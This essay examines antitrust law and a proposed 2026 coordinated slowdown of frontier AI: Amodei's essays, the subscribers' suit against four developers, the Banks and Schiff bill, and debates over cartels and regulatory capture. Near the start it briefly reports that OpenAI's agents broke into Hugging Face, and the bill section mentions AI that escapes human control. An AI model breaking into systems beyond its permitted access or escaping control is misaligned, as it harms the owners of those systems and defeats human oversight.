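Rival suppliers and open-weight models make customers less dependent on any one developer, but competition may also push developers to test their models less. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers coordinate to slow down. Antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition, and it is especially strict with competitors who agree to produce less. Six days after the proposal, chatbot subscribers sued four of those developers.

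### The dispute in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduce a bill to exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes a coordinated slowdown and a narrow antitrust waiver |
| 14 September | Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for an exemption |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |
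| 18 September | Four subscribers sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes legislation |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei wanted developers to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed itself to that step alone. Under the proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider deal that included authoritarian states. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the agreement among companies would need government mediation and a waiver for certain safety conversations.

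By November, Amodei was relying more on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

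Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, a company that slows down alone can achieve little by doing so.

### How competition can weaken safety

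Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion a year in profit. Each can test its next model fully or cut the tests short and launch early. If both make the same choice, each earns $5 billion. If only one cuts its tests, it earns $7 billion and its rival $3 billion. But each firm that cuts its tests also raises the chance of an accident that would turn the public against AI, which costs both firms an expected $1 billion. A firm's profit then depends on both choices:

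| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests fully | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Firm cuts tests | $6 billion | $3 billion |

If each of two competing AI developers would earn $1 billion more by cutting its safety tests, whatever the other does, both will cut them. In this example, each then earns $3 billion, when each would have earned $5 billion if both had kept their tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

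The result depends on how much a firm gains by launching early. If customers waited for proof of reliability, and an early launch therefore took only $0.5 billion from the rival, both firms would do better to test fully. Legal liability could have the same effect. If a firm that cut its tests expected to pay an extra $1.5 billion in compensation, it would no longer gain by cutting them.

Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety, and calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he reports similar effects with customers. This is one executive's account, but it fits the higher transparency scores of companies that sell to businesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,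 objects that Anthropic's strategy also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies show that they take their rivals' conduct into account. The Future of Life Institute recorded weakened pledges to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and three of these companies have made some of their precautions depend on other developers:

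- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 warns that its adoption of the protections it describes may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.
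- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, whether it delays a model depends partly on what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic's research institute argued in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The institute also said it expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

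Under these policies, one careless competitor could give several others grounds to lower their standards. A new supplier can therefore make customers less dependent on existing suppliers while making everyone's models less safe. The policies don't prove that competition has made anyone test less, because a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has a reason to blame its rivals.

### What counts as an agreement

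Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, applies only when two or more parties agree to restrain trade. An unsigned understanding between competitors counts as an agreement. A company that slows its AI development on its own doesn't break this rule, even if its rivals then do the same. The Supreme Court held in *Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone is not enough to support a claim of conspiracy.

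Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the **rule of reason**, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements are illegal **per se**, which means that the court doesn't consider the companies' reasons. Price fixing is one example, and agreements to restrict output usually fall into the same category. Felstead, drawing on a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, compared four ways to pause AI development:

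| Kind of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses when any developer's model fails its tests | Uncertain |
| Agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High |
| Legal requirement | A law orders them to pause | None |

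A pause is more likely to work if developers have to notify one another of dangerous results, let someone verify that they have stopped and face consequences for cheating. But Felstead points out that those features would also prove an agreement in court.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Developers could reply that an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product, but a cautious company lawyer would be reluctant to rely on that untested argument.

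### Were the public statements an agreement?

The subscribers' case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and treble damages, so a subscriber who proved a $20 loss could recover $60.

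The public statements alone look like weak evidence of an agreement. Amodei's essay committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators, which does not restrict anyone's output. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal, but agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing on which models to delay and for how long. US law also generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their competitors.

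The private talks could matter more. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that they had gone on for several weeks. The talks would do little to help the plaintiffs if the companies discussed only how to test models. But if they discussed release dates and then delayed their models, a court could read the public statements as part of an agreement. Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as voluntary and unilateral, though a company might also say that about a delay it had unlawfully agreed to with competitors.

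### What developers can already do together

Developers already cooperate on safety without a waiver. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead lists other forms of cooperation, including sharing accident reports, developing common tests and pooling computing power for safety research. If the companies don't discuss prices or launch plans, such cooperation is much easier to defend than a pause because it doesn't require anyone to sell less. A 2004 law also applies the more lenient rule of reason to organisations that set technical standards. Miller, a lawyer, concludes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

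Uncertainty about antitrust law can still prevent lawful cooperation. Just Security reported that company lawyers do not feel able to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems. Small start-ups may find cooperation harder than large firms do because they have less money for legal reviews. The US antitrust agencies' general guidance on cooperation between competitors lapsed in 2024, and the agencies have since opened an inquiry into whether to replace it.

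### The Banks and Schiff bill

Sen. Jim Banks (2026) presented the July bill as a "narrowly tailored" protection for companies that share information about threats. Sen. Adam Schiff's announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), emphasised distillation attacks, in which foreign rivals train their models on American models' answers. But the text of the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI.

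The companies would have to act only to reduce certain security risks, such as AI that helps with biological weapons, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department what the risk was and how far the restriction would reach, but they wouldn't need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the required purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

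The notices would be exempt from public records requests, so a customer might not learn that its suppliers had agreed to hold back a better model. The bill also states that it does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but this statement covers only the sharing of information and assistance, not agreements to delay a model. A court might well find that a delay with one of those aims failed the "exclusive purpose" test, but the bill could rule out such delays directly.

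Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that supporters also tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. The Trump administration was hostile to the companies' requests for a broad exemption, calling them "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

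A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition for their own profit. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model, and releasing both models wouldn't change their market shares or prices. If they agreed not to build the models, each would save $5 billion and their customers would miss out on a better product. The same agreement might prevent an accident, so an outsider couldn't tell from the companies' profits whether they had made it for safety or for profit.

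A slowdown could also benefit the leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Karpf rejects the idea that the industry should regulate itself.

Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel could form, because technology executives are used to fighting one another and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants no part in one. The two-firm example supports this, since a firm that would gain by cutting its tests would also gain by breaking a promise to slow down. That incentive makes a harmful cartel less likely to last, but it has the same effect on a useful safety agreement unless someone can check that the companies are complying.

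A slowdown by the American leaders alone might make customers less dependent on them. If the leaders stopped for three months while the developers of open-weight models kept working, the leaders' advantage could shrink from about four to eight months to about one to five. It would probably shrink by less than three months, because some developers learn from the leaders' models. Amodei wants to maintain controls on chip exports to China, which would slow many of the developers who might otherwise catch up.

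### Rules that shut out newcomers

Companies can also restrict competition without an agreement among themselves by persuading the government to do it. **Regulatory capture** occurs when an industry shapes regulation to protect established firms at the public's expense. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* gives the hypothetical example of drug companies designing an approval process for generic drugs that is too expensive for any generic manufacturer to complete. It compares this to Amodei's proposal to let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

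Several critics have financial interests too, though these don't all point the same way:

- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Investors in start-ups have reason to prefer lighter rules.
- Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and could profit if rules protected it, which makes the criticism more credible. But Lonsdale's firm also backs other technology companies.
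- Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites Gomez in an account of how safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Cohere would benefit if those companies' proposals failed.

Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that expects legislation to take years might want to cooperate with competitors in the meantime. But once the law was in force, a company that only wanted to be required to behave safely would no longer need the exemption.

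The details of the rules matter more than Amodei's motives. Expensive tests could shut out start-ups unless the rules had size thresholds like those in California's law. Open-weight developers have a different problem, because they can't withdraw a released model that later fails a test. Amodei's November proposals would also protect against regulatory capture in two ways. Federal rules would mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with them would not shield a developer from lawsuits over harm it caused.

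### What each remedy would do to dependence

| Remedy | Who sets the pace | Main effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust waiver | The developers | Gives a few companies joint control over when customers get better models |
| Guidance from regulators | Each developer | Makes safety cooperation easier without letting developers control supply |
| Government-run talks | Developers and officials | Adds public oversight if the officials publish the results |
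| Rules for every developer | Legislators and regulators | Limits developers' discretion but makes customers depend more on officials |

An antitrust waiver would increase dependence most if it covered delays, as the Banks and Schiff bill does. A waiver limited to security flaws and accidents would carry much less risk, because companies would still compete over what they sell and when.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, asked a group of antitrust specialists it had chosen whether AI developers need special protection to slow down together. Most opposed a formal exemption, though at least one would consider an exemption for explicit coordination. The most common view was that guidance would help, and some suggested that the Justice Department review specific plans in advance through its business review letters. One preferred direct regulation,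 arguing that the leading developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives. Another warned that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, companies would soon cite many other social goals.

These answers are useful on the law, but antitrust specialists have no special knowledge of how dangerous AI is or how quickly developers need to act. Guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so while it could make a case like *Buist* harder to win, it could not prevent one.

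Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one. Officials could keep prices out of these talks and invite smaller developers and customers. But the officials' presence would not make an unlawful agreement legal. The Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had tacitly approved it. Private talks with officials can also create a new dependence, as the government-vetted preview of GPT-5.6 did.

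Binding rules solve the antitrust problem most completely, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. They also solve the problem in the two-firm example, because if both firms have to test fully, neither can gain by cutting its tests, and they can still compete on price and quality. The rules would have to cover every developer selling to the same customers, including foreign developers, or the least careful would gain an advantage. A government could also block a model for poor reasons, so customers would need published criteria and a right of appeal, which users of Claude Fable 5 did not have in June.

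Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasise institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations. A hospital that keeps enough doctors to work without its AI software is safer whether developers race or slow down, and it can prepare without anyone's permission. Resilience works less well against an accident that spreads faster than institutions can respond, which is the kind Amodei fears most.
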